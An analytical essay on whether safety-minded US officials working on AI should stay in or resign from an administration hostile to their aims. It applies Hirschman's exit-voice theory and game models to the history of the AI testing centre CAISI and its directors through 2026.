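# Whether AI safety officials should stay or resign when an administration opposes their aims

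## What officials can do when a government opposes their aims

Officials who disagree with the government they serve can stay and argue, stay and keep quiet, leave quietly, or leave publicly. Political scientists have long studied this choice in foreign ministries, environmental agencies and dictatorships. Since January 2025, people in the United States government who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have also faced it.

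An engineer might join CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to find out whether new AI models could help someone build a biological weapon. After a new administration takes office, her superiors might move two of her colleagues to other work and ask her to help write guidance that she thinks will weaken the tests. She could draft it and try to keep the most important tests in, or she could refuse. She could also leave for an AI company that would pay her several times her salary, or for a non-profit that would let her say what she thinks. If she leaves, someone who cares less about the tests may get her job, or the post may stay empty.

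An official is safety-minded here if she holds her post largely to reduce serious harm from AI. Her government is hostile if its leaders reject that aim or rank it well below others, such as the speed of development. Hostility ranges from indifference to cutting the budget for the work, ordering staff to stop, or turning the office to an opposite purpose. Indifferent leaders might still change course if they learn something new, but leaders who have heard the case and decided against it are much less likely to. Hostility can also fade or harden within a single term, and an election can end it, so the decision to stay or resign always depends partly on predicting how hostile the government will be.

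### Who can dismiss whom

In the United States, the president or agency head can dismiss a political appointee at any time, and such appointments reach well below the cabinet. Golden (2000), in *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, a study of federal agencies under Ronald Reagan, described the two main routes to these posts. One is Schedule C, a class of appointments that Dwight Eisenhower established. The other is the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service, where a 1978 law lets non-career appointees hold up to 10 per cent of the places. Together they gave presidents more than 2,300 lower-level posts to fill. Reagan's Civil Rights Division tested the ideology of candidates for such posts, so a safety-minded appointee in a hostile administration is likely to be someone the vetting missed, or someone whose president changed course. The job usually ends with the administration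 anyway, so an appointee who leaves early gives up access and probably any later post from the same party.

Career officials give up more by resigning: job security, pension years, seniority, and the chance to serve under the next president. Managers have traditionally needed cause to dismiss them, but that protection has never kept them from losing influence. Golden recounts how administrations used loopholes in the 1978 law to transfer and demote staff they considered uncooperative, and drew up "hit lists" of others. They also assigned line work to lower-level appointees and gave career staff isolated tasks without telling them the overall strategy. The protection against dismissal is now in dispute too. *Fire At Will* (Alexander and Holloway, 2026) compares dismissal at will with dismissal for cause in response to the current effort to remove tenure. The best-known part of that effort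 is Schedule F, a job category that strips policy-related career posts of protection.

Technical specialists on AI often start with weaker job protection. New federal employees serve a probationary period, typically a year, in which managers can dismiss them with little process. Others hold fixed-term appointments, which a superior can let expire. Few of these specialists lose money by leaving, but they do lose access to things outsiders cannot see, such as classified intelligence and, where companies share them, unreleased models.

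Unpaid advisers sit on committees or work for the government a few days a month, and whoever appointed them can usually dismiss them. Because they keep their main jobs, they lose little by resigning except the chance to be heard, and the government loses little too.

### Hirschman's theory

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked what customers or members do when the quality of a firm, school or state declines. Some leave, which he called exit. Others try to change the organisation from within, by anything from grumbling to organised protest, which he called voice. When people leave, revenue or membership falls, so managers learn that something is wrong but little about what it is. People who use voice explain what is wrong, but this takes effort and may fail, so a person with a good alternative is tempted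 to leave instead.

The people who notice decline first and mind it most are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example is a public school that gets worse. The parents who care most about quality, and can pay, move their children to private schools. The public school now has fewer pupils but no financial reason to improve, and it has lost the parents who could have said exactly where it was failing. Hirschman thought that such a school might do better if nobody could leave. He also observed that managers who dislike criticism may welcome departures, and may even create limited ways for their critics to leave. The US government's 2025 offer of paid leave to staff who agreed to resign later could have the effect of removing critics, whatever its purpose.

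Loyalty, by which Hirschman meant attachment to an organisation rather than obedience, slows the loss of members. Loyal members stay longer than a dispassionate comparison of alternatives would justify, and spend the time looking for ways to repair the organisation. Their complaints have force partly because leaders know they could leave but would rather not.

About a year into Donald Trump's first term, Notice & Comment's *Bureaucratic Exit and Loyalty under Trump* applied Hirschman's theory to federal staff, which was difficult because officials can be loyal to different things. Those loyal to the presidency, or to the idea that civil servants should carry out elected leaders' wishes, have little reason to object, while those loyal to their agency's statutory mission have plenty. Staff have less basis for this second kind of loyalty in an office that one president created by executive action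 and the next can redefine. The commentary also identified lawyers who can move to law firms and scientists who can move to industry as the staff who can leave most easily. AI engineers must find leaving easier than almost any other staff do. By Hirschman's reasoning, they are valuable critics but also likely to leave without speaking up, especially because those who leave quietly may be able to return.

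Career data support part of this. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis found that the civil service is largely stable when the presidency changes hands. But in some agencies, they estimated that political factors raised turnover among senior staff by 30.9 per cent over an administration's first three years. Senior career staff seemed most affected in agencies whose views differed from the president's. Turnover rates do not show whether the officials who left were the best critics.

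The most committed officials may not be the first to resign. Cameron and de Figueiredo (2020), in *Quitting in Protest*, modelled an official who must either carry out a policy that the president imposes or quit. Quitting does not stop the policy, but it spares the official a part in it, which they call having "clean hands". An election and a second round of policymaking follow. In this model, the officials furthest from the president are the most inclined to stay, because a friendlier successor might let them shape policy. A very moderate official under a broadly friendly president may also stay, hoping to soften what comes next. A range of moderates between these two groups quit, and as the parties alternate in power, the agency is left with committed partisans and staff who put little effort into policy. But an official who expects the decisive choices about AI to come before the next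 election gains little by waiting for it.

Unlike a customer who switches brands, an official who resigns still lives with what the government does. If the engineer at CAISI resigns and weaker testing makes a disaster more likely, she runs that risk along with everyone else. Hirschman made this point about public goods, such as defence or public education, which affect people whether or not they help to provide them. Parents who move a child to a private school still live among people the public school taught. Because exit is never complete in such cases, an official has a reason to stay for as long as her presence makes the policy even slightly better. If she does leave, she has a reason to say why and to keep fighting from outside. Many seem to do this. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a 2026 conference paper using LinkedIn data, reports that policy-motivated federal staff leave disproportionately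 for non-profits, where they continue to influence policy.

Hirschman argued that people who stay in an organisation to prevent something worse can become trapped. As the organisation deteriorates, preventing further harm seems more urgent, so they find it harder to leave even as the case for leaving grows. His example was the Vietnam War, and he drew on James Thomson's account of why officials who doubted the war kept silent.

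### When a government has reason to listen

Hirschman mostly treated decline as an accident that managers would want to correct once they knew of it. Under a hostile government, what an official regards as decline may be exactly what her superiors intend, so reporting it tells them nothing new. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) reworks the theory for deliberate harm, as a game between a citizen and a government. An earlier version, *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006), treats voice as a costly capacity to take part in setting policy, and exit as something leaders can prevent by choosing policy well. The 2017 game applies to an official with little change.

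The government has taken away something the official values, such as a testing programme, which is worth 1. She moves first. She can leave, for a payoff of E, the value of her best alternative relative to staying in silence. She can stay in silence, for a payoff of 0. Clark and colleagues call this choice "loyalty", though in their game it means only that she has no better option. Or she can object, at a cost of c. The government then restores the programme or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again whether to leave or stay. Keeping her is worth L to the government, so it gets L if it restores the programme, 1 if it ignores her and she leaves, and 1 + L if it ignores her and she stays.

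Solving such a game starts with the last move. After the government has ignored her, she leaves only if E is above 0. If she would stay, the government ignores her, because that gives it 1 + L rather than L. If she would leave, ignoring her gives it only 1, so it gives way only when L is greater than 1. Objecting therefore works only if the government needs her more than it wants the programme gone (L > 1) and she would leave if ignored (E > 0). Even then, she will object only if winning, which is worth 1 − c to her, is at least as good as leaving at once.

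The numbers below are invented for illustration, with the cost of objecting fixed at 0.3.

| The official's position | E | L | If she objects | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government needs her; her alternative is decent | 0.4 | 1.5 | It gives way and she gets 0.7 | Objects |
| The government can spare her; same alternative | 0.4 | 0.5 | It ignores her and she leaves with 0.1 | Leaves at once, for 0.4 |
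| The government needs her; she has nowhere better to go | −0.2 | 1.5 | It ignores her and she stays with −0.3 | Stays silent, for 0 |
| The government needs her; her alternative is excellent | 0.8 | 1.5 | It gives way and she gets 0.7 | Leaves at once, for 0.8 |

The last row describes the engineer with the industry offer, who leaves without complaining even though a complaint would have succeeded. The government would have preferred a complaint, because it gets 1 instead of 1.5 when she leaves.

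The outcomes change when each side is unsure of the other's position. A government that doesn't know whether an official could leave may give way to one who could not, so an official without alternatives benefits from keeping that private. An official who doesn't know whether the government needs her may object and discover that it does not, or may leave without objecting. Clark and colleagues also analyzed a version in which the government first decides whether to take the benefit at all. In that version, a government that depends on people with good alternatives does not take it from them. This is discouraging for an official whose superiors have already gone ahead, because they have probably judged that they can spare her or that she will not leave, and her objection works only if they judged wrongly.

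The game only partly fits the situation of officials. It assumes that L is positive, but some governments want certain officials gone and would welcome a threat of resignation. Only the citizen can end the relationship in the game, whereas a government can dismiss an employee, which makes objecting riskier for anyone without protection. The basic version also gives both sides full information. When leaders are careless or ill-informed about what a policy will do, an objection can change their minds without any threat behind it. People also sometimes organise because they cannot leave, and a minister may find it harder to ignore a letter signed by two hundred career scientists than an objection from one.

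### Between silence and public resignation

An official who objects has several courses open short of resigning in public.

- She can put the objection in writing. A memo leaves a record, and her superiors must either answer it or be seen not to. The US State Department has kept a formal Dissent Channel for this purpose since 1971.
- She can ask to step aside from one task. Recusal in the strict sense deals with conflicts of interest, but officials also ask on grounds of conscience for someone else to do the work. She keeps her post and her other projects. The policy usually goes ahead.
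- She can report to an inspector general, the independent watchdog inside an agency, or to members of the legislature. This suits lawbreaking, waste or a concealed danger. It suits a lawful policy that she merely thinks unwise much less well, and many disputes over AI are of that kind.
- She can threaten to resign. The threat works under the conditions in the game, and it is hard to use twice, because an official who threatens and then stays has shown her superiors what her alternatives are worth to her.
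- She can leave quietly. That preserves friendships and a possible return, and she no longer has to carry out the policy. Her superiors need not answer any argument, and the public learns nothing.

An official can combine these courses. The engineer might write her memo, ask not to work on the guidance, and decide privately which instruction would make her resign. If that instruction comes, she can still voice her objections as she leaves, as Mike Cox did when he left the Environmental Protection Agency in 2017. In a letter that Cameron and de Figueiredo quote, Cox wrote that many of the agency's staff were increasingly alarmed about its direction, and that the administration's policies ran against what most Americans wanted the agency to do.

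## AI safety officials in the US government since 2025

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let her staff test new models before release.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and left the future of the US AI Safety Institute unclear. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February. In the LinkedIn post announcing her departure, quoted by Insurance Journal, she wrote that she was confident the institute's future was bright. She later joined Anthropic to head its "beneficial deployments" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*).

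Later that month, the administration's dismissals of probationary staff across the government reached NIST. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that every probationary employee there expected to lose their job, and that the cuts would gut the AI Safety Institute. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that up to about 500 people could be dismissed. Some had already received verbal notice, although officials had not decided how many would go. Most of the institute's employees were on probation because the office was new, and Axios could not tell whether the administration was targeting their work or just the people it could dismiss most easily. The staff had some reason to suspect that their work was the target, since Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about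 safety", and the institute's employees had not been invited to attend.

The cuts turned out much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the offices that run the CHIPS programme of semiconductor subsidies, and none were technical staff. So at most 31 came from the institute, and none of those were people whose job was testing models. The number may be zero, since neither Axios nor Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) gave a separate figure for the institute. NIST made the dismissals even though a federal court in California had ruled that the government's personnel office could not order agencies to dismiss people.

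These figures cover only one round of dismissals and exclude anyone at the institute who took the deferred resignation offer or looked for other work because the threat alarmed them. Nobody seems to have published a count of those people. Still, a technical employee who resigned in late February because she expected to be dismissed would have given up a job she was not about to lose. Jim Secreto, a former deputy chief of staff to Biden's commerce secretary, told Axios at the time that the administration should keep the technical, non-partisan staff even if it wanted a different policy, because it would need them to carry it out.

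In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its focus moved from safety in general to national security risks and to resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, as Robertson reported for The Verge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But CAISI continued testing models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that found shortcomings and security risks, and it published another in May 2026. An official who worried mainly about cyberattacks could probably have kept doing much the same work under the new name, and her new superiors would have welcomed findings against Chinese models. An official who worried about humans losing control of AI had fewer opportunities to work on that risk.

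### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He lasted four days, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The timing was poor because Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February, after it refused to loosen its safeguards against use in autonomous weapons and surveillance.

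Accounts of what happened to Burns differ. According to MeriTalk's summary, the Washington Post's sources said that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the conservative Daily Signal, a Commerce official said that Burns was still being onboarded when the department "decided to move in a different direction" and picked someone else.

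The accounts differ over whether Burns had taken up the post, though in both the Commerce account and the Post's he did not choose to leave. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since he was in his first four days and had presumably not finished the hiring paperwork. An earlier version of Mitchell's article said that he would leave CAISI, which implies that he was already there. The Post's account gives a reason for the change of direction, which the Commerce account does not, and it fits better with what others reported. Goldman wrote that the administration dismissed Burns, and that unnamed officials told reporters nobody had informed them of his appointment.

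Kelly's move may have made things harder for him. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden officials, including Kelly, may have contributed to the bad feeling between the company and Trump's technology advisers. If so, earlier departures helped make government unwelcoming to former staff of Anthropic, one of the few employers where people learn to test advanced models.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was a more conventional choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research.

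### The policy turn of spring 2026

The administration's position on testing shifted while CAISI was changing directors. In early May CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the White House was studying an order under which companies would release models once "they've been proven safe", as with a new drug.

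A year earlier, senior officials had ridiculed this kind of caution. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalled that David Sacks, then Trump's AI and crypto czar, had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", and that Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), had complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained an atmosphere of fear. Platformer attributed the change to a single model, Anthropic's Mythos, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that officials came to regard it as a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, though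 this would have worsened its relations with the government.

On 21 May the administration announced a delay to its planned order. In *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, the Democratic congressman Liccardo (2026) described the administration's approach, including this delay, as "whiplash-inducing". Trump then issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It told the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

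A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, whose staff had been told to stop publishing their evaluations. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter of 26 June to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd accepted the need for secrecy in some areas and praised the NSA's expertise. But he noted that outside researchers and companies use CAISI's findings, including its warnings about DeepSeek, and he asked the White House to let the centre publish as far as possible. He argued that openness would help American companies compete, a reason the administration might accept, and did not appeal to AI safety in the broad sense that the institute's founders had in mind.

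It apparently did not accept it. In August members of Congress were still asking why the reports had stopped, and in November CAISI was still not publishing. Staff who stayed at CAISI through the renaming had waited eleven months for the government to resume pre-release testing. About a month later, it stopped them from publishing the results.

### Fall's resignation and the move towards the White House

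Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. Collins (2026) noted in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. In a statement published in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), the Commerce Department said only that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also become acting director of CAISI.

A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. This could be true, but in April the department had called Fall "the next Director" without mentioning a short stay, and a search that began in late June or early July could also mean that the department had learned he was leaving. Fall resigned six weeks after the reports about publication, while the administration was arguing internally over whether to restrict Chinese models. There is no public evidence that either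 prompted his resignation.

The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. By October it had not, and the White House was taking a larger part in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three unnamed senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. The same report said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage CAISI jointly with him about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. If the White House had felt left out of Burns's appointment, the invitation may have been the remedy, but the timing is the only evidence for this.

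That month Trump also put his Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of AI policy. The post covers broad questions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), well beyond a spy chief's usual work. Clayton leads a task force with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibility for them (Political Wire, 2026, *New AI Czar Unveils Goals*, citing the Wall Street Journal). Its report should appear around the beginning of February 2027.

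CAISI also had a new name by then, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report of 8 November, described CAISI as having no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. CAISI had lost staff, but AP didn't say how many. Two former government officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

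People who follow the centre disagree about whether being closer to the president is good for its work. Some fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that a small office with little money might gain prominence and funding. Officials might have a better chance of being heard before a decision, but if the White House ignored them, the public might be less likely to learn what they had found.

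### What the staff who stayed contributed

If everyone at the institute had left in February 2025, the government would have had no civilian office with experience of testing unreleased models when Mythos arrived. Running forty evaluations requires experienced staff and companies willing to share their models, and the administration could hardly have assembled both in the few weeks between its alarm over Mythos and the agreements of early May. Secreto was right to the extent that the government, after changing its policy, did find a use for the experts it had nearly dismissed.

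Published accounts attribute the change in policy to Mythos and a few senior people. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took those worries seriously enough to help reopen contact with Anthropic. No account names a CAISI employee who persuaded anyone. The press seldom credits career staff, and their evaluations may well have reached Bessent or Wiles in some form, but nobody has published a memo, testimony or recollection that shows it.

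The evidence of what they did is somewhat better for June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The dispute concerned jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and led the company to take the models down. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was at the G7 summit. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that Commerce's teams led the technical discussions. These presumably drew on CAISI's testers, but several other bodies also took part, including the NSA, OSTP and Cairncross's office, so it is difficult to say how much CAISI contributed to the outcome.

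The government could also use other people for cyber testing. The NSA was already running Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and the June order gave the main role in this testing to the NSA and two other agencies. In the game described earlier, L, the value to the government of keeping these officials, rose in the spring of 2026, but not enough to let them insist on publishing. The government may have fewer substitutes for CAISI's staff in other fields, such as biological weapons.

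The committed officials in Cameron and de Figueiredo's model stay on to wait for a friendlier successor. In CAISI's case, the same president partly changed his position in the second year of his term, because a company had built an AI model, Mythos, that frightened his cabinet. An employee deciding in June 2025 whether to stay could not have predicted Mythos, but she might reasonably have guessed that AI would soon do something alarming enough to change minds in Washington. That guess would have been more useful to her than any forecast about the election.

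### The White House advisers

The people with the most influence over AI policy in this period worked in the White House, and most of them did not oppose the administration's aims. Two of the main ones, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were Silicon Valley investors. They helped design a policy friendly to the industry and worked with Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council to stop states from regulating AI. Sacks also pushed for looser controls on selling advanced chips to China.

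Sacks gave up the post in March 2026. Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that he had used up the 130 days a special government employee may serve. He then became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and continued to argue in public. In July, as the administration debated restrictions on Chinese models, he wrote that the push for restrictions mainly served OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly".

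*Top Trump AI/Data Center adviser to leave the White House* (Zakrzewski, 2026) reports that Krishnan told colleagues in June that he would leave at the end of the month to start an outside institution to influence technology policy. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, also planned to leave, which Axios described as a further loss of technical expertise.

Sacks, the most prominent sceptic, left his post only a few weeks before the administration took up testing again. His absence may have made the policy change easier, but Mythos appeared at almost the same time and would have been difficult for anyone in his position to dismiss. The available evidence isn't enough to separate the two effects.

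Dean Ball is closer to the kind of official who faces this choice. In November 2024, before joining the government, he set out how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously. He became a senior adviser at OSTP in 2025 and was the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, which the White House released that July with more than 90 recommendations. He left the following month. Shortly afterwards, in the Statecraft interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he explained in unusual detail how a junior person in an office with no formal power had managed to produce the plan.

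Job titles mattered much less than Ball had expected. It mattered more whether people wanted him in meetings, and on a technical subject they wanted someone who could answer questions immediately. He visited the agencies in person. Most importantly, he drafted the plan, so he chose between departments' comments when they conflicted. He also sent each department only the passages that concerned it, which meant some 20 to 40 small negotiations in parallel instead of one large one. About three-quarters of the text was in place by late April, and he spent the next two and a half months winning support from the people who would have to carry it out. When Marco Rubio reorganised the National Security Council in late May, much of its work on AI passed to Ball by default.

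He had done most of the research before he arrived. He found the White House a poor place to develop new ideas because everything there happens on short timescales and staff can't test an argument in public. This was one reason he left. Another was that the next stage was implementation, such as getting the intelligence agencies to monitor Chinese AI companies, and he thought people who knew those agencies would do it better. He also wondered whether staying would turn him into one more official blocking other people's ideas.

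Ball was describing his own success, and he liked the administration, whose atmosphere he called collaborative and congenial. Before hiring him, the personnel office had asked questions to test whether he could predict the president's position on an issue and argue for it. His experience is therefore weak evidence about whether an official can moderate leaders who have decided against her. It does suggest that an official who shares most of her leaders' aims can have a good deal of influence in a few months, particularly if she arrives with a detailed plan before the policy is written. The same skills might have had no effect on leaders who already had a settled view of AI safety.

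Dean Ball has been freer to press for safety measures since he left government. In May 2026, he and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser on AI, published a New York Times article calling for mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models and tighter controls on chip exports (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Ball also criticised the White House's handling of Mythos as improvised licensing. He later joined OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, a move he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

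### Whether anyone has resigned in protest

As of November 2026, no federal AI official appears to have made a principled resignation since Trump returned to office, meaning one with some sign that disagreement with the government prompted it. Kelly praised the institute on leaving, and Ball praised his colleagues. Fall may have disagreed with something, but he did not say so.

This finding is fairly reliable for directors and White House advisers, since reporters covered each of their departures and would have wanted to report any dispute. It is less reliable for the staff below them, because an engineer could have left CAISI with a bitter LinkedIn post or an angry email to colleagues without any press coverage.

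These officials had good alternatives, so their quiet departures fit Hirschman's theory. Those alternatives may also discourage them from speaking out after they leave. An AI company that needs the government's goodwill has little reason to hire someone who has just denounced the government, and the Anthropic dispute showed how much that goodwill can matter. None of the officials who left has given this as the reason for their silence.

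Budd, who objected publicly to the halt in publication, did not depend on the White House for his job. The two former officials who told AP about CAISI's new reporting arrangement spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for people still working there.

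## The case for staying

Americans who feared Donald Trump began debating whether to serve under him before the 2016 election. A career lawyer at the Justice Department started the debate by asking Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal site Lawfare, whether people like him should stay if Trump won. Wittes (2016), in *More on Donald Trump and the Justice Department*, replied that staying was the least bad option for career officials in every agency, but that they should resign as loudly as the law allowed if asked to do something illegal or unethical.

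Others went further once Trump had won. Hennessey (2016), in *The Duty To Serve in Trump's America?*, drew on her time as an NSA lawyer to argue that reasonable experts had a duty to accept even political posts. According to Kathleen Clark's survey of this advice, *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (2021), the columnist Ross Douthat and the historian Richard Kohn told Republican foreign-policy experts much the same. The New York Times' *Stay On, for Your Country* (2016) extended Douthat's reasoning to nearly all public servants. The law professor Oona Hathaway's students were asking whether they could still join the government, and in Just Security's *Work for the Trump Administration?* she told them to do so. In Just Security's *Anticipating Trump*, David Kaye, a former State Department lawyer, gave reasons to stay but said that he himself might well leave, and he declined to recommend either.

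Former officials again advised staff to stay before Trump's second term. Barbara McQuade, a former US attorney, told The Washington Times (2024) that the Justice Department needed people of integrity who would say when something was wrong, and that staff might "just ride it out".

These writers combined several claims that can be true or false independently. An official may be unable to change any decision and still be better than her replacement. She may also achieve nothing for two years and then be the only person who knows how to do something the government suddenly wants done.

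### Moderating decisions from inside

Hathaway started from the size of the government, in which some 4,000 political appointees direct more than two and a half million civilian employees. Those employees usually know their agencies better than the appointees do, and they make millions of small decisions that no appointee sees. She took her evidence from a critic of this power, Michael Glennon, who had complained that security officials kept Barack Obama from changing much of George W. Bush's policy. Hathaway thought the same inertia could check Trump, and that even junior staff could shape the options early, so that nobody ever gave an illegal order. She also thought Trump had few settled convictions, which left more for his staff to decide.

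Staff can moderate only leaders who are open to persuasion or not paying attention. Barno and Bensahel (2016), in *A Moral Guide to Serving in the Trump Administration*, advised officials to ask whether the policies they disliked came from inexperience or from ideology. Inexperienced leaders can learn from their staff, so the case for serving them is stronger. An official who heard Vance's Paris speech in 2025 could not easily have told how firm the administration's view of AI safety was, and that view partly changed the following year.

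For staying to help, the decision also has to pass through the official's office. Kaye's experience shows how leaders can bypass that office. Under Bush, he and other State Department lawyers argued that the Geneva Conventions should protect people detained in the war in Afghanistan. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, and military lawyers at the Pentagon supported them, but they mostly lost. Bush accepted that the conventions applied but denied prisoner-of-war status to everyone sent to Guantanamo. Justice Department lawyers had been advising the White House in secret, and Kaye understood that State Department lawyers had little part in the later debate about torture.

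CAISI's staff are in a similar position on cyberattacks, where other agencies now lead the testing. They probably have more influence over technical details, such as which dangerous tasks a test includes, because few appointees could check their choices.

Insiders can also help critics outside government. Clark cites Maria Stephan's argument that people defending civil liberties from outside need ethical civil servants inside. Wittes (2016), in *How to Serve in a Trump Administration*, explained how this could work without leaks. Officials had sometimes told him which public-records requests would be worth filing. He advised officials to write down their objections in the least classified form possible, so that a later request would produce them. Senator Budd's letter about CAISI relied on findings the centre had already published, but outsiders cannot request a document they don't know exists.

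### Who would get the job

The lawyer who wrote to Wittes also worried that someone less likely to resist improper orders would replace him. Wittes expected plenty of such people to seek vacant posts and preferred "uncomfortable holdovers ready to walk out". Hennessey feared that political hacks would take over powerful intelligence jobs.

On this argument an official need not persuade anyone of anything. She only has to do less damage than the next person would. The value of staying can be written as

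V = (a − s) − h

where a is the harm she prevents by staying, s is the harm that would be prevented if she left, whether by a successor or because the post was empty, and h is the harm she helps to carry out.

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that the CAISI engineer's superiors want guidance that would drop ten useful tests. If she drafts it, she can keep four of them. But her skill would also make the weakened guidance look sounder than it is, which she considers as bad as losing one test.

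| If she leaves | a | s | h | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A less careful person drafts the guidance and keeps one test | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| An equally careful person drafts it and keeps four | 4 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| The post stays empty and her superiors draft it themselves, keeping none | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The post stays empty and nobody finishes the guidance, so all ten tests survive | 4 | 10 | 1 | −7 |

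An official should stay if her successor would be careless and leave if her successor would be just as good. If nobody would replace her, the choice depends on whether her superiors need her to carry out the policy. If they do, her work makes the harm possible, and leaving is the most useful thing she can do. Kaye described this possibility when he wrote that a large outflow of lawyers might deprive the administration of the tools to do wrong.

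She will not know which row applies. If she gives the four outcomes probabilities of 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent, staying is worth 0.7 of a test on average. If she moves ten percentage points from the careless successor to the stalled guidance, the average falls to −0.2, so a small change in a guess about office staffing can reverse the answer.

Whether h should count in the second row is open to dispute. The equally careful successor would presumably make the guidance look just as respectable, so someone who cares only about results would leave h out and call staying and leaving equal. Someone who thinks an official must answer for her own part in a wrong, even if someone else might have done it, would still count h in full.

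The formula also leaves out what she could do elsewhere. A non-profit might let her develop better tests, and she should subtract the value of that work from the value of staying. Wittes took such alternatives into account when two people with Justice Department job offers asked whether they should still accept them. He told them that they had no duty to seek out ways to sacrifice themselves, and that they might reasonably prefer to represent people harmed by Trump's policies. Still, he asked them to consider who would make prosecutors' decisions if everyone with scruples stayed away.

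Officials tend to estimate these numbers in their own favour. Luban's *Complicity and Lesser Evils* tells a fable, loosely based on a lawyer in Nazi Germany, about an official who stays because he assumes "some ignorant radical" would replace him. The assumption is flattering and hard to disprove from inside the office. An official can partly guard against this bias by looking at who filled the last few vacancies. At CAISI, an experienced science administrator followed Burns as director, and then the post had no permanent holder. Neither outcome fits the fear that a zealot would take over. If an engineer resigns, the most likely result may be a vacancy or a less skilled tester, since few people know how to test advanced models and AI companies pay them far more.

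For people outside government, the argument also depends on whether the administration will hire them. *‘Never Trump’ National-Security Experts Fear They Are Blacklisted* (Nakamura, January 2017) reported that Republican experts who had signed letters against Trump were now ready to serve, but that hardly anyone was calling them. Burns's removal from CAISI may be a more recent example.

### Keeping knowledge until someone wants it

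Wittes (2016), in *Reflections on Service in a Trump Administration*, added that the country would eventually move on from Trump and would then need experienced people who remembered how the government had worked before. In late 2024 the departing attorney general, Merrick Garland, similarly told career lawyers at the Justice Department that they were its "historical memory", as quoted in Law360's *Rank And File DOJ Attorneys Will Keep Calm And Carry On* (2024).

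The argument for staying to preserve knowledge is strongest when that knowledge is not written down. A successor can read the State Department's old legal opinions, but may not learn from them which arguments persuaded the Pentagon. The argument also depends on the next government wanting the knowledge and on enough colleagues staying to keep the office working. CAISI had little such knowledge to preserve in January 2025, when it was barely a year old. By May 2026, its staff had probably learned things about getting access to unreleased models, and about what goes wrong in testing them, that reports may not record.

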